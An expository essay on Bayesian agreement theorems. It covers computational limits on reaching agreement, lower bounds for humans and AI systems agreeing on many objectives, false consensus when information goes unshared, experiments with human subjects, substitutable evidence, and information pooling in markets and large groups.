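A short conversation is impractical if each message takes billions of years to compute. When 10,000 yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ states, and no computer can add up probabilities over all of them. Ann and Ben could agree at once by ignoring their evidence and both saying 1/3. To rule this out, Aaronson required them to imitate perfect Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knows all their evidence and reads the whole transcript, could hardly tell the difference.

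He assumed that Ann and Ben can calculate the quantity for any state and can draw random states that fit either person's initial evidence. Before the conversation, Ann draws many states that fit her evidence. For each one, she works out what Ben would know and draws many states that fit that. She keeps alternating between herself and Ben, adding one level of draws for each message. When Ben speaks, she gives more weight to the imagined states in which he would have said something similar, and takes the weighted average as her new estimate.

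Random sampling gives only approximate estimates, so Ann may send the wrong message if her true posterior is very close to the boundary between two possible messages. Ann and Ben therefore add a little random noise to every number they announce, which hides small errors. They still agree within $2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages.

The number of steps doesn't depend on how many facts describe the world, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$. Even for a 50% chance of agreeing within 50 percentage points, it is more than $2^{36{,}864}$, so going through all $2^{10{,}000}$ states would be faster. Aaronson replies that the first efficient method for a problem is often impractical and that later ones improve on it. He also points out that his procedure wastes most of its samples, because he doesn't assume that Ann can draw states that fit what Ben has said so far. A faster version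 may therefore be possible, but no person or machine could use this one. Later protocols reach agreement efficiently by not requiring full Bayesian reasoning.

Aaronson concluded that the fundamental reason people disagree is that they don't share a common prior, as the agreement theorems assume, rather than that conversations take too long or the calculations are too hard. In his view, differences in priors are part of what makes people different. His example is Shakespeare's Julius Caesar, who dismisses the omens and goes out on the Ides of March. Aaronson suggests that Caesar would have been a different person if he had thought somebody was likely to kill him.

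### Many people and many objectives

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long people and capable AI systems would take to agree on what the systems should do. A later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), considers $N$ participants who must agree on $M$ objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective assigns each of $D$ possible situations a score between 0 and 1. Participants may have different priors, but they are honest and cooperative, and their information partitions are common knowledge. They succeed if, for every objective, each pair's expected scores are within ε of each other with high probability.

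Nayebi proves that in some cases any method must use a number of bits proportional to at least

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this bound, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. A stronger result applies when each bit changes probabilities by only a limited factor and the participants first construct a common prior. If their priors differ by at least $\nu$, they need at least on the order of $MN^2\,(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits. The number of possible situations, $D$, therefore affects this bound, although it didn't affect Aaronson's, because the participants have to overcome differences in their priors. If 50 yes-or-no features describe a situation, $D$ is about $10^{15}$.

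Nayebi also gives a procedure. Participants talk until their posteriors could have come from a common prior, adopt that prior, and then follow Aaronson's protocol for groups. The paper puts the number of messages at no more than the order of

$$M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The second term is larger than it needs to be, because Nayebi quotes Aaronson's bound with $\delta^2$ in place of $\delta$. With the original bound, the term would be $M^2N^5/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$.

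More seriously, the first step seems to need a further condition. Suppose Ann and Ben have no private information, and she starts at 90% and he at 10%. Each already knows what the other will say, so they learn nothing from talking, and no common prior fits both of them. In Sethi and Yildiz's example, people do have private information, but they can share all of it and still disagree. The procedure can work if the participants' combined information identifies the situation exactly, because different priors then no longer matter. This problem doesn't affect the lower bounds.

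Nayebi concludes from the lower bounds that building all human values into AI systems is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list of objectives instead. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi defended this on the principle that anything inefficient for ideal reasoners should be avoided in practice. But the bounds describe the worst case, and actual human values may be related in ways that let people settle several at once. The communication required also grows only in proportion to the number of objectives. It becomes overwhelming when that number is enormous, as it would be if every possible situation had its own objective.

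## Agreement that leaves information unshared

Two people can agree on a probability that differs from their pooled posterior, the probability they would hold if they shared all their information. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a *false consensus* in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*.

A false consensus can't be more accurate on average than the pooled posterior, though it may be closer to the truth in a particular case. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that whatever Bayesian agents conclude after several rounds of debate is a *garbling* of their pooled information, meaning that somebody who had all the information could have produced the same conclusion by ignoring or blurring part of it. The same is true of a weighted average of their opinions.

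The consensus is the probability of the event given the states still on the public list, so it equals the average of the pooled posteriors in those states, weighted by the prior. The consensus is false if the pooled posterior in the true state differs from this average.

### Coins and dice

In Kong and Schoenebeck's example, Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and estimate the probability that the coins landed differently. Suppose Ann's coin lands heads. Ben's is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she says 1/2. She would have said the same after tails, so her announcement rules out none of the four possible outcomes. Ben says 1/2 for the same reason, so they agree and the dialogue ends. If they had told each other how their coins landed, both would have known the answer.

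Now suppose they each roll a fair die, and the event is that they roll the same number. Whatever Ann rolls, Ben has one chance in six of matching it. Both say 1/6 and never revise it, although the pooled posterior is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Five times out of six the rolls differ, and the consensus is off by only 1/6. When the rolls match, it is off by 5/6, because both still think a match is unlikely.

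Larger groups can do even worse. Suppose three people each receive a random digit and want to know the last digit of the sum. Each person assigns a probability of 1/10 to every possible answer, however long they exchange probabilities. Even if two of them showed each other their digits, they would learn nothing about the answer. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) uses agents with random numbers to prove a general result of this kind. For any number of agents, there are games in which perfect play earns almost the maximum, while exchanging opinions until everyone agrees earns very little. In more complex games, these earnings can be as close to zero as one likes.

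Ann and Ben can tell that their consensus might be false. Each knows what the other could have observed, so each can work out what the pooled posterior might be. In the coin example, both know that it is either 0 or 1, so 1/2 must be wrong. They stay at 1/2 only because the procedure limits them to announcing probabilities. An onlooker who hears two people say "one half" has no sign that the consensus might be false.

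Changing the order of speakers sometimes exposes a false consensus. In Polemarchakis's table with two rows and three columns, Ann and Ben agreed on 1 if she spoke first and on 1/2 if he did. Kong (2023), in *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements*, points out that if the same evidence leads to different agreements, at least one of them must be false. Kong uses this to model ambiguous pictures, such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. But a consensus that is the same whoever speaks first can still be false. The two coin tossers, for example, say 1/2 in either order.

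### Evidence that may overlap

In the next example, people do learn from each other, but not enough. Somebody picks one of two coins at random and tosses it twice. One of the coins lands heads 90% of the time and the other lands tails 90% of the time. Ann and Ben each see one of the two tosses, selected at random and independently for each of them. Each knows which toss they saw, but not which the other saw. The event is that the chosen coin favours heads.

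Suppose both saw heads. Each starts at 90%, so they already agree. When Ann says 90%, Ben learns that she saw heads too, but there is an even chance that she saw the same toss he did. If she did, both see heads whenever that one toss lands heads. Otherwise, both tosses must land heads. The probability that both see heads is therefore

$$\tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac12(0.9)^2 = 0.855$$

with the coin that favours heads, and

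$$\tfrac12(0.1) + \tfrac12(0.1)^2 = 0.055$$

with the other. The two coins were equally likely at the start, so Ben's new posterior is

$$\frac{0.855}{0.855 + 0.055} \approx 0.940.$$

He says 94%. Ann can tell that he saw heads, because after tails he would have said 50%. She can't tell which toss he saw, so she moves to 94% as well, and they stop there.

If they had also said which toss they saw, they would have reached a different posterior. If both saw the same toss, the second report would add no information, and the pooled posterior would be 90%. If they saw different tosses, it would be 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 98.8%. The consensus of 94% is the average of these two, with a weight of about 55% on the same toss and 45% on different ones, so it is wrong in both cases.

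When one of them sees heads and the other tails, they must have seen different tosses, so both move to 50%, the pooled posterior. In this example, people end up pooling their evidence only when they start out disagreeing.

Kong measures how serious a false consensus is by the amount of relevant information that remains unshared, and calls this amount *regret*. It is measured in bits. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely gives one bit of information.

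| Question | Consensus | Pooled posterior | Information left unshared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did two fair coins land differently? | 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 1 bit |
| Do two fair dice match? | 1/6 | 0 or 1 | 0.65 bits |
| Does the coin favour heads, after two reports of heads? | 94% | 90% or 98.8% | 0.03 bits |

The loss in the last row is small, though it would matter to someone who wanted to be 95% sure before acting. Its size also depends on Ann and Ben judging correctly how likely their evidence is to overlap. If they wrongly assumed they had seen the same toss, they would stay at 90%, and if they wrongly assumed they had seen different ones, they would go to 98.8%. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) finds that when experts make such mistakes while answering repeated surveys, their final consensus can be "almost arbitrary and uninterpretable". As a remedy, it proposes a procedure that returns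 the experts' combined evidence together with the probability.

### Why exact numbers usually reveal everything

Fair coins are a special case. If Ben's coin lands heads 51% of the time, Ann should say 49% when hers lands heads and 51% when it lands tails. Ben can then work out from her first announcement how her coin landed, so he knows the answer.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that the dialogue leads to the pooled posterior in one step with probability 1 when the states, partitions and event are fixed and the common prior is picked at random from all possible priors.

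The reason is that two different pieces of evidence almost never produce exactly the same number. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be two of Ann's cells. She announces the same posterior in both only if

$$\frac{P(E \cap A_1)}{P(A_1)} = \frac{P(E \cap A_2)}{P(A_2)}.$$

A randomly chosen prior has no chance of satisfying this equation, just as a dart has no chance of hitting a line of zero width. Ann has finitely many pairs of cells, and so finitely many such equations, so the prior will almost certainly satisfy none of them. Each number she might announce then belongs to only one cell, and Ben can infer her cell from the number. He combines it with his own and announces the pooled posterior, which Ann adopts.

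The only exceptions are cells in which Ann is certain. She says 0 in every cell that rules out the event, so Ben can't tell these cells apart. But he doesn't need to, because the pooled posterior is 0 in all of them.

### How much the result depends on precision

Suppose Ann and Ben each roll a slightly unfair die and see only their own result. For each die, the probabilities of rolling 1 to 6 are 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17.0%. If Ann rolls a six, she announces a 17.0% probability that the dice match. Only a six leads to this number, so Ben knows whether they match, and Ann learns this from his reply. With fair dice, both would announce 1/6 whatever they rolled, and neither would learn anything. The exchange is informative here only because the probabilities differ, by at most 0.6 percentage points.

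If they round to whole percentages, almost all of it disappears. Suppose both have rolled a six. Ann says 17%, as she would have after any roll except a one. Ben learns only that she didn't roll a one, which raises his estimate to 20.3%, so he says 20%. He would have said this after any roll from two to six. Ann now knows that he didn't roll a one either, and she says 20% too. They stop there, although their two rolls together prove that the dice match.

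Small mistakes can also do more harm when the last digits of a number carry more information. If Ann rolls a five but says 17.0% instead of 16.8%, Ben will conclude that she rolled a six. If he has a six too, he will become certain of a match that didn't happen.

To give each of $2^{100}$ cells its own number, Ann would have to calculate and announce her posterior to about 30 decimal places. This would send all her evidence in code, and it would be easier to send the evidence itself.

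Coarser announcements can still produce agreement. If Ann and Ben use Aaronson's "high", "low" or "medium" messages to agree within 20 percentage points, Ann says "medium" unless her estimate differs from that of the observer, Charlie, by more than five points. With the slightly unfair dice, the difference never exceeds 0.4 points. She and Ben would therefore both say "medium" whatever they rolled, which counts as success under the procedure.

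Actions often reveal even less than rounded numbers. Kong and Schoenebeck compare false consensus to *herding*, where people choose in turn between two products and copy earlier buyers, even though together they know enough to choose better. In both cases, what people reveal is too coarse to convey what they know, although herders act only once and people in a dialogue can keep revising.

Real problems also probably don't resemble priors picked at random. Manufacturers try to make dice fair. A bank that splits a vault code between two managers wants each half to be useless without the other. People also often assign equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no reason to think one more likely than another, which creates exact ties. For example, if two detectives each have a phone number and want to know whether the numbers match, neither has much reason to think one number more likely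 than another.

The example of the overlapping tosses also depends on a tie. If each observer had a 60% chance of seeing the first toss instead of 50%, then after two reports of heads, Ben would reply 93.1% if he had seen the first toss and 94.8% if he had seen the second. Ann could then tell which one he saw, and her next announcement would be the pooled posterior. But if they rounded to the nearest five percentage points, he would say 95% in both cases.

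The 1982 result therefore guarantees little for people who round or make mistakes. A more useful guarantee would depend on how people's evidence is related, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove one for evidence that is independent once the outcome is known.

### Experiments with people

Economists have tested whether people can extract information from each other's announcements. In *Public and Private Information*, McKelvey and Page (1990) gave participants private evidence and let them act on it. After each round, the experimenters published a statistic summarising everyone's actions, and the participants acted again. Perfect Bayesians would eventually have pooled all their information, but the participants pooled only some of it.

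Linardi (2010), in *Information and Motivation In Organizations*, tested the two-person dialogue directly. Thirty people at the California Institute of Technology each played 22 rounds with randomly chosen partners. In every round, a computer picked one of two or three boxes containing known proportions of black and white balls, and each partner privately saw one ball drawn from that box with replacement. The partners then took turns announcing a probability for each box until they had made five announcements. Each report earned up to 25 cents, less a penalty based on squared error, so players did best by being honest.

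In one problem, box X had a 40% chance of being the right one, and 79% of its balls were black, compared with 13% in box Y. A Bayesian who saw a black ball would say 80% for box X, and one who saw a white ball would say 14%. These numbers are easy to tell apart even after rounding, so the first announcement should have revealed the ball's color. In theory, the second announcement should then have been the pooled posterior.

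People's reports were noisy. When people saw the same colour in the same problem again, they gave a different answer 81% of the time. A partner who knows this can't be sure what a report means, so he should revise his own answer less than he would after an exact report. His reply then adds more noise.

Linardi measured the distance between reports as the square root of the summed squared differences across the boxes. Partners started 0.35 apart on average and ended about 0.17 apart, so about half of their disagreement disappeared. Their distance from the pooled posterior fell much less, from about 0.30 to 0.24. In a problem with two boxes, a distance of 0.24 means being off by about 17 percentage points. Nearly all the progress came from each person's first revision. Second revisions brought partners slightly closer together but didn't make them significantly more accurate.

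The table compares the four problems Linardi used, with errors given as average distances from the pooled posterior. "Noise tolerated" is the level of noise, in Linardi's model, at which an outsider would do no better by adopting a pair's report than by keeping the common prior. Linardi estimated the actual noise from people's initial reports.

| Share of black balls in each box | Error of the prior | Error of first report | Error of last report | Noise tolerated | Estimated noise |
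|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79%, 13% | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| 15%, 85%, 30% | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 30%, 60% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 40%, 60%, 80% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

In the first two problems, the noise was below the tolerated level, and an outsider would have gained a lot by listening to the pair. In the last two, it was above that level, and she would have done better to ignore them. Linardi (2017) reports the same pattern in *Accounting for noise in the microfoundations of information aggregation*. The number of boxes mattered less than the strength of the evidence, since people did better with three boxes and informative balls than with two boxes and uninformative balls.

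These comparisons depend partly on how close the prior already was to the pooled posterior. In the last two problems a single ball gives little information, so even the pooled posterior is close to the prior, and a noisy report can easily be further from it than the prior is. The same applies to rounds in which partners saw different colours. At most 20% of reports in those rounds were closer to the pooled posterior than the prior was, compared with at least 60% when both partners saw the same colour. In the problem with 79% and 13% black balls, one ball of each colour takes the pooled posterior for box X to 49%, only nine points above the prior. A report had to fall between 40% and 59% to be closer than the prior, and somebody who had seen a black ball would have started at about 80%.

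## When consensus equals the pooled posterior

Ann and Ben each test the same patient for a disease, and before the tests the patient has a 50% chance of having it. Ann's test is right 80% of the time and Ben's 90%, and the tests' errors are independent. Both come back positive, so Ann's posterior is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.9.

In odds, that is 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. Ann's result is four times as likely if the patient is ill as if he is healthy, and Ben's is nine times as likely. Together the two results are 36 times as likely, so the pooled posterior is 36/37, or about 0.973. This is higher than either posterior and well above their average of 0.85.

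When the prior odds $o_0$ are not even, each person's odds $o_i$ already include them, so the formula has to avoid counting them more than once:

$$\text{pooled odds} = o_0 \times \frac{o_1}{o_0} \times \frac{o_2}{o_0} \times \cdots \times \frac{o_n}{o_0}.$$

The multiplication is correct only if the evidence is *independent given the answer*, meaning someone who already knew whether the patient was ill would learn nothing about Ben's result from Ann's. If both tests used the same contaminated sample, both could be wrong for the same reason, and multiplying would make Ann and Ben too confident.

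Separate sources do not guarantee this kind of independence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes two experts with a coin of unknown bias, like Aumann's. Each has seen one toss land heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. If they saw the same toss, the pooled posterior is also 2/3, and if they saw different tosses, it is 3/4. Multiplying their odds would give 4/5, which is wrong in both cases. Different tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but the experts are forecasting the next toss, not the bias. If that toss lands heads, the coin probably favours heads, which makes it more likely that both experts saw heads.

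### One announcement each

When their evidence is independent given the answer, Ann only has to say "0.8". Ben doesn't need to know which test she used or what it showed, because any evidence that takes her from even odds to 4 to 1 also multiplies his odds by 4. He says "0.973", and Ann adopts his number. With the fair dice, by contrast, "one sixth" could stand for any of six rolls, and Ben needed to know which.

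Kong and Schoenebeck show that the same procedure works for a group of any size. Each speaker multiplies the previous speaker's odds by the strength of her own evidence, and once everyone has spoken, the final odds give the pooled posterior. The order of speakers doesn't affect the result.

### How much can stay hidden

People usually round their numbers or say something vaguer, such as "probably". Kong and Schoenebeck's main theorem covers these conversations too. It measures evidence by *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning the evidence reduces uncertainty about the answer. If $W$ is the answer and $X$ is somebody's evidence, then

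$$I(X;W) = H(W) - H(W \mid X),$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, the uncertainty is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This is one bit when $p$ is 1/2 and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1.

Ann's test provides 0.28 bits of information about the patient and Ben's provides 0.53. Together they provide 0.64 bits, less than the sum of 0.81, because Ben's result adds only 0.36 bits once Ann's is known. Two pieces of evidence are *substitutes* when, as here, each is less informative once the other is known. The results of two fair coin tosses are *complements* when the question is whether they differ, since each provides nothing alone and the two together provide one bit.

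Suppose $n$ people have talked, and each still has at most $\varepsilon$ bits of information about the answer that the conversation has not revealed. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the people's evidence is independent given the answer, then together they have at most $n\varepsilon$ bits of unrevealed information about it.

The proof depends on an identity that holds for any evidence $X_A$ and $X_B$:

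$$I(X_A;X_B) - I(X_A;X_B \mid W) = I(X_B;W) - I(X_B;W \mid X_A).$$

The first term on the left is the information Ann's evidence gives about Ben's. The second is the information it would give about Ben's to someone who already knew the answer, which is zero under the independence condition. The left side therefore can't be negative, so the right side can't be either. This means Ben's evidence gives no more information about the answer to someone who has seen Ann's than to someone who hasn't. So several people's evidence together never provides more information than the sum of what each person's provides alone, a property called *subadditivity*.

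Talking preserves the independence. What Ann says depends only on her own evidence and on what everybody has already heard, so it rules out some of her possible observations without linking the rest to Ben's. Subadditivity therefore also applies to the information left at the end. If each of the $n$ people has at most $\varepsilon$ bits left, together they have at most $n\varepsilon$.

If two people have at most 0.01 bits each, at most 0.02 bits can remain. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability an onlooker would give after hearing the conversation is then typically within about eight percentage points of the pooled posterior. For a hundred people, the same 0.01 bits each add up to a limit of one bit. A yes-or-no question never involves more than one bit, so the theorem then guarantees nothing.

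### Rectangle substitutes

Consensus can equal the pooled posterior even when the evidence isn't independent given the answer. If Ann and Ben both read the same test result, their evidence is completely dependent, but they have nothing left to pool. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a condition that allows this overlap.

It uses Charlie, the observer who hears the whole conversation but has no evidence of his own. Suppose the conversation has narrowed Ann's possible evidence to a set $S$ and Ben's to a set $T$. Ann has actually observed σ and Ben has observed τ. There are then four estimates to compare:

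- $\mu_{\sigma\tau}$ is the pooled posterior.
- $\mu_{\sigma T}$ is Ann's estimate. She knows her own evidence, and that Ben's is in $T$.
- $\mu_{S\tau}$ is Ben's estimate.
- $\mu_{ST}$ is Charlie's estimate.

The evidence satisfies *rectangle substitutes* if, for every possible $S$ and $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_{\sigma\tau}-\mu_{S\tau})^2 \mid S,T\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_{\sigma T}-\mu_{ST})^2 \mid S,T\big].$$

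The left side is the average squared distance Ben would move if Ann showed him all her evidence. The right side is the same quantity for Charlie. So Ann's evidence must never move Ben, who has evidence of his own, more on average than it moves Charlie, who has none. The name comes from picturing Ann's possible evidence as the rows of a table and Ben's as the columns. Every conversation leaves some rows and some columns possible, and together these form a rectangle.

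Frongillo and colleagues say that two people with estimates $a$ and $b$ *ε-agree* if $\tfrac14\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2] \le \varepsilon$. They prove that if the evidence satisfies rectangle substitutes and a conversation of any kind brings two people to ε-agreement, then each person's average squared distance from the pooled posterior is at most

$$10\,\varepsilon^{1/3}.$$

To see why, let $d$ be the average squared gap between Ann's and Ben's estimates at the end of the conversation. Cut the scale from 0 to 1 into $N$ intervals, each no longer than $2/N$. Since the two estimates are usually close, we can place the cuts so that they fall into different intervals with probability at most $N\sqrt d$.

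We can give Ben Ann's evidence in two steps. First he learns only which interval her estimate is in. He could usually have guessed this, because his own estimate is normally in the same interval, so the average squared movement of his estimate is at most $2N\sqrt d$. Then he learns everything else she knows. By the rectangle condition, this moves his estimate no further than it would move Charlie's if Charlie also knew the interval. Charlie's estimate would start inside the interval and move to Ann's, which is also inside it, so its squared movement is at most $4/N^2$.

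Squared movements at successive steps add up, as the drops in error do in Aaronson's proof, so Ben's total is at most $4/N^2 + 2N\sqrt d$. Choosing $N = d^{-1/6}$ makes this bound $6d^{1/3}$, which is below $10\varepsilon^{1/3}$ because $d$ is at most $4\varepsilon$.

### How weak the guarantee is

The cube root makes the guarantee very weak. To ensure an average squared error of at most 0.01, which corresponds to being about 10 percentage points off, ε must be $10^{-9}$. Ann and Ben's estimates must then typically be within 0.006 percentage points of each other. If they are typically one percentage point apart, the theorem only limits their average squared error to 0.29. Always guessing one half would do better, since the squared error could never exceed 0.25.

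Much of this weakness comes from inferring accuracy from agreement. Frongillo and colleagues also analyse a conversation in which Ann and Ben each state their initial estimate once, rounded to the nearest 10%. Under rectangle substitutes, their average squared error is then at most 0.01. Once Charlie has heard Ann's rounded number, the rest of her evidence can move him by at most 10 points, so it can't move Ben further on average. With the slightly unfair dice, the same rounding would have removed all the useful information, which was in the decimals. For people whose evidence meets the condition, one exchange of round numbers guarantees as much accuracy as agreement to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

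The theorem also limits later disagreement. In general, two people can nearly agree for a long time before a message makes their beliefs diverge. Under rectangle substitutes, people who nearly agree are already near the pooled posterior, and more conversation can't move them farther from it on average.

### Why the condition covers every rectangle

A simpler condition, *weak substitutes*, requires the inequality only before anybody has spoken. Frongillo and colleagues show with an example that this is not enough. Ann and Ben both see the same coin toss, and each receives a private bit, 0 or 1. If the coin lands heads, their bits match with 90% probability. If tails, they differ with 90% probability. The question is whether the bits differ.

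Both say 10% when the coin lands heads and 90% when it lands tails, whichever bits they have. They always agree, and neither learns anything from the other, although comparing their bits would reveal the answer. Their estimate is off by 10 percentage points nine times out of ten, and by 90 otherwise.

Weak substitutes holds here because Ann and Ben both saw the coin. Ann's evidence would reduce expected squared error by 0.16 for Charlie, who has seen nothing, and all of that reduction comes from the coin. It would reduce Ben's expected error by only 0.09, all from her bit, because he has already seen the coin. Once everyone knows how the coin landed, her bit doesn't reduce Charlie's expected error at all, but it still reduces Ben's by 0.09. Shared evidence can therefore make two people's evidence look like substitutes even when their private evidence is complementary.

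In the previous section's example of overlapping tosses, consensus did not equal the pooled posterior for a similar reason. Ann's knowledge of which toss she saw is useless by itself, but combined with Ben's knowledge of which toss he saw, it shows whether they saw the same one.

The result degrades gradually if the condition nearly holds. Suppose that, however one divides the table into rectangles, the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by at most δ on average. The squared error after ε-agreement is then at most

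$$10\,\varepsilon^{1/3} + \delta.$$

In the example with the matching bits, δ is 0.09, and so is Ann and Ben's actual average squared error. For the two fair coins, both are 1/4.

According to Neyman, the condition is the same as weak substitutes if Ann and Ben each have only two possible observations. With more possible observations, it is stronger than weak substitutes, but a positive fraction of all evidence structures still satisfy it. This is a much weaker claim than the 1982 result that exact announcements work for almost every prior, but it leads to a guarantee that still holds when announcements are rounded.

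### The choice of error measure

Some large disagreements have a small squared error. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of two people who estimate the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and one in ten billion. They almost agree by squared error, although the first would spend a lot of money on precautions that the second would think absurd.

The measure also affects whether two pieces of evidence count as substitutes. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and each of two independent tests always detects it but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. One positive result raises a patient's probability of disease from 1% to about 9%, and a second raises it to about 50%. The first test reduces expected squared error by 0.0008 and the second by 0.0041, so they look like complements. But the first reduces expected uncertainty by 0.033 bits and the second by 0.028, so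 by this measure they are substitutes, as Kong and Schoenebeck's proof requires. Evidence that is independent given the answer can therefore fail the rectangle condition for squared error, but it always satisfies the condition for information.

Frongillo and colleagues extend their theorem to many error measures, including this one. The guarantee for this measure has a similar form, of order $\varepsilon^{1/3}(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. When people's evidence is independent given the answer, Kong and Schoenebeck's limit of $n\varepsilon$ is far better.

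### Questions on which a false consensus is impossible

Whether consensus equals the pooled posterior can also depend on which quantity people estimate. The three people with random digits can never find the last digit of their sum by exchanging estimates of that digit. If they exchange estimates of the sum itself, someone with a 7 says 16, because the other two digits average 4.5 each. The others can then work out her digit, so everybody knows the sum after one round.

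The economists Peter DeMarzo and Costis Skiadas identified the relevant property in the late 1990s, in work on financial markets. A quantity is *non-separable* if, under some prior, everybody would give the same estimate whatever they had observed, even though their combined evidence could show that the estimate was wrong. Otherwise it is *separable*. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) gives an example in which two traders agree that a security is worth 3/2 when its value is 0. Both know that it can only be worth 0, 1, 2 or 3, so both know that their agreed price is wrong.

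Any quantity that is a sum of contributions, one from each person's evidence, is separable. Suppose everybody's estimate is $v$, whatever they have observed. The difference between the quantity and $v$ then averages zero in each of Ann's cells, so it is uncorrelated with anything she knows, including her own contribution. The same holds for everybody else's contribution, so the difference is uncorrelated with the sum of the contributions, which is the quantity itself. A quantity can be uncorrelated with its difference from $v$ only if it never varies, so it must equal $v$ in every state that is still possible.

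Much the same argument works for probabilities when people's evidence is independent given the answer. Multiplying odds adds their logarithms, so each person contributes one term to the logarithm of the pooled odds. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013), in *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, use this to prove that if people's posteriors are common knowledge, the consensus equals the pooled posterior, however they reached it. At a consensus, each person's term is uncorrelated with the pooled posterior, so the sum of the terms is too. But the pooled posterior always rises with that sum, so the two can be uncorrelated only if neither varies any more.

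Separability depends on both the question and who knows what. If one person held all three digits, even the last digit of the sum would be separable, because she would announce it. A non-separable question produces a false consensus only for some priors. People who start from a different prior may reach one of those priors after a few rounds, or they may never reach one.

### When people want to profit from what they know

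Traders may do better by hiding what they know or by misleading others for a while. Michael Ostrovsky nevertheless proved in 2012 that a market in a single security eventually pools all the traders' information in every equilibrium if and only if the security is separable. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) extends this to markets with any finite number of securities. If the price of a separable security settled at a wrong value, some trader could keep making money by correcting it, so the wrong price couldn't be an equilibrium. With a non-separable security, some priors lead everyone to report the same price and learn nothing. Traders who think only about their next trade also pool their information if and only if the security is separable, and they do so in a finite number of rounds.

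The extension to several securities suggests fixing a bad question by asking another one as well. The three people with digits will never find the last digit of their sum by estimating only that digit, but they will if they also estimate the sum.

Whether people share their evidence early depends on whether it is a substitute for other people's. Kong and Schoenebeck consider a market that pays traders for improving a public probability, as measured by a logarithmic score. A trader's expected payment is the number of bits of information she adds. Suppose Ann can trade both before and after Ben. With the two disease tests, she earns 0.28 bits by revealing her result first and 0.10 bits by waiting until Ben has revealed his, so she reveals it immediately. With the two fair coins, she earns nothing by going first and one bit by going last, so she waits, and if Ben could also wait, neither would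 want to go first.

Frongillo and colleagues leave open which markets both reward people for taking part honestly in such a conversation and make the resulting agreement accurate.

### Publishing only an average

People sometimes hear only a summary of everyone's opinions, such as an average forecast or a poll result. Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page proved in 1986 that repeatedly publishing a suitable statistic of people's posteriors leads them to a consensus. In 1990 Lars Tyge Nielsen and four co-authors, including McKelvey and Page, extended the result from probabilities to estimates of any quantity.

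For an average, the reason is short. Let $q_i$ be person $i$'s posterior and $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Within the cell of the meet, $M$, each posterior is an average of $Y$ over that person's own cell, which implies that

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y, q_i) = \operatorname{Var}(q_i).$$

If the average posterior is common knowledge, it is constant on $M$, so its covariance with $Y$ is zero. The variances of the individual posteriors therefore sum to zero. Variances are never negative, so every person's posterior is constant on $M$, and by Aumann's argument these posteriors are all equal.

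McKelvey and Page's process of publishing averages guarantees a consensus, but not necessarily a good one. The two coin tossers, for example, would publish an average of 1/2 and stop. But the process also makes the posteriors common knowledge, so Mossel and colleagues' theorem applies. If people's evidence is independent given the answer, publishing averages is therefore enough to pool all of it, at least for perfect Bayesians.

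### Large groups

In a large group, people may not need to pool everything to be right. Mossel and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for evidence that is only *uncorrelated* given the answer. This means that once the answer is known, the strength of one person's evidence, measured in log-odds, has no correlation with the strength of anybody else's. Suppose the prior is even and $n$ such people agree on a probability, by whatever process. The answer they consider more likely is then correct with a probability of at least

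$$1 - \frac{4D}{n + D},$$

where $D$ measures how noisy each person's evidence is. For people whose evidence is right 70% of the time, $D$ is 5.25. The formula then guarantees 80% accuracy for a hundred people and about 98% for a thousand. For 36 people or fewer it guarantees less than 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. If the evidence of the hundred people were fully independent given the answer, their consensus would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

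The difference arises because people whose evidence is uncorrelated can still depend on a common source. In one of Mossel and colleagues' examples, everyone's evidence comes from a single hidden report. Three quarters of the group receive it correctly, and a randomly chosen quarter receive the opposite. The report itself is wrong with probability about $3/(4n)$, which is just enough to make any two people's evidence independent given the answer. A group of 100 will be wrong about 0.8% of the time, even if they tell each other everything. If each person also has a private coin toss, and the true answer is encoded in the combination of all the tosses, the group is nearly always right but still leaves decisive evidence unshared.

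When people announce only which answer they favour, even a very large group can be wrong. Mossel and colleagues imagine a Senate of 100 people who share their evidence with each other and then announce the answer they prefer. The other citizens each have only one weak piece of evidence, so they adopt the Senate's answer. All of this can be common knowledge, but the other citizens' evidence goes unused. If the Senate had five members, each with evidence that is right two thirds of the time, the whole country would be wrong 21% of the time, whatever its population.

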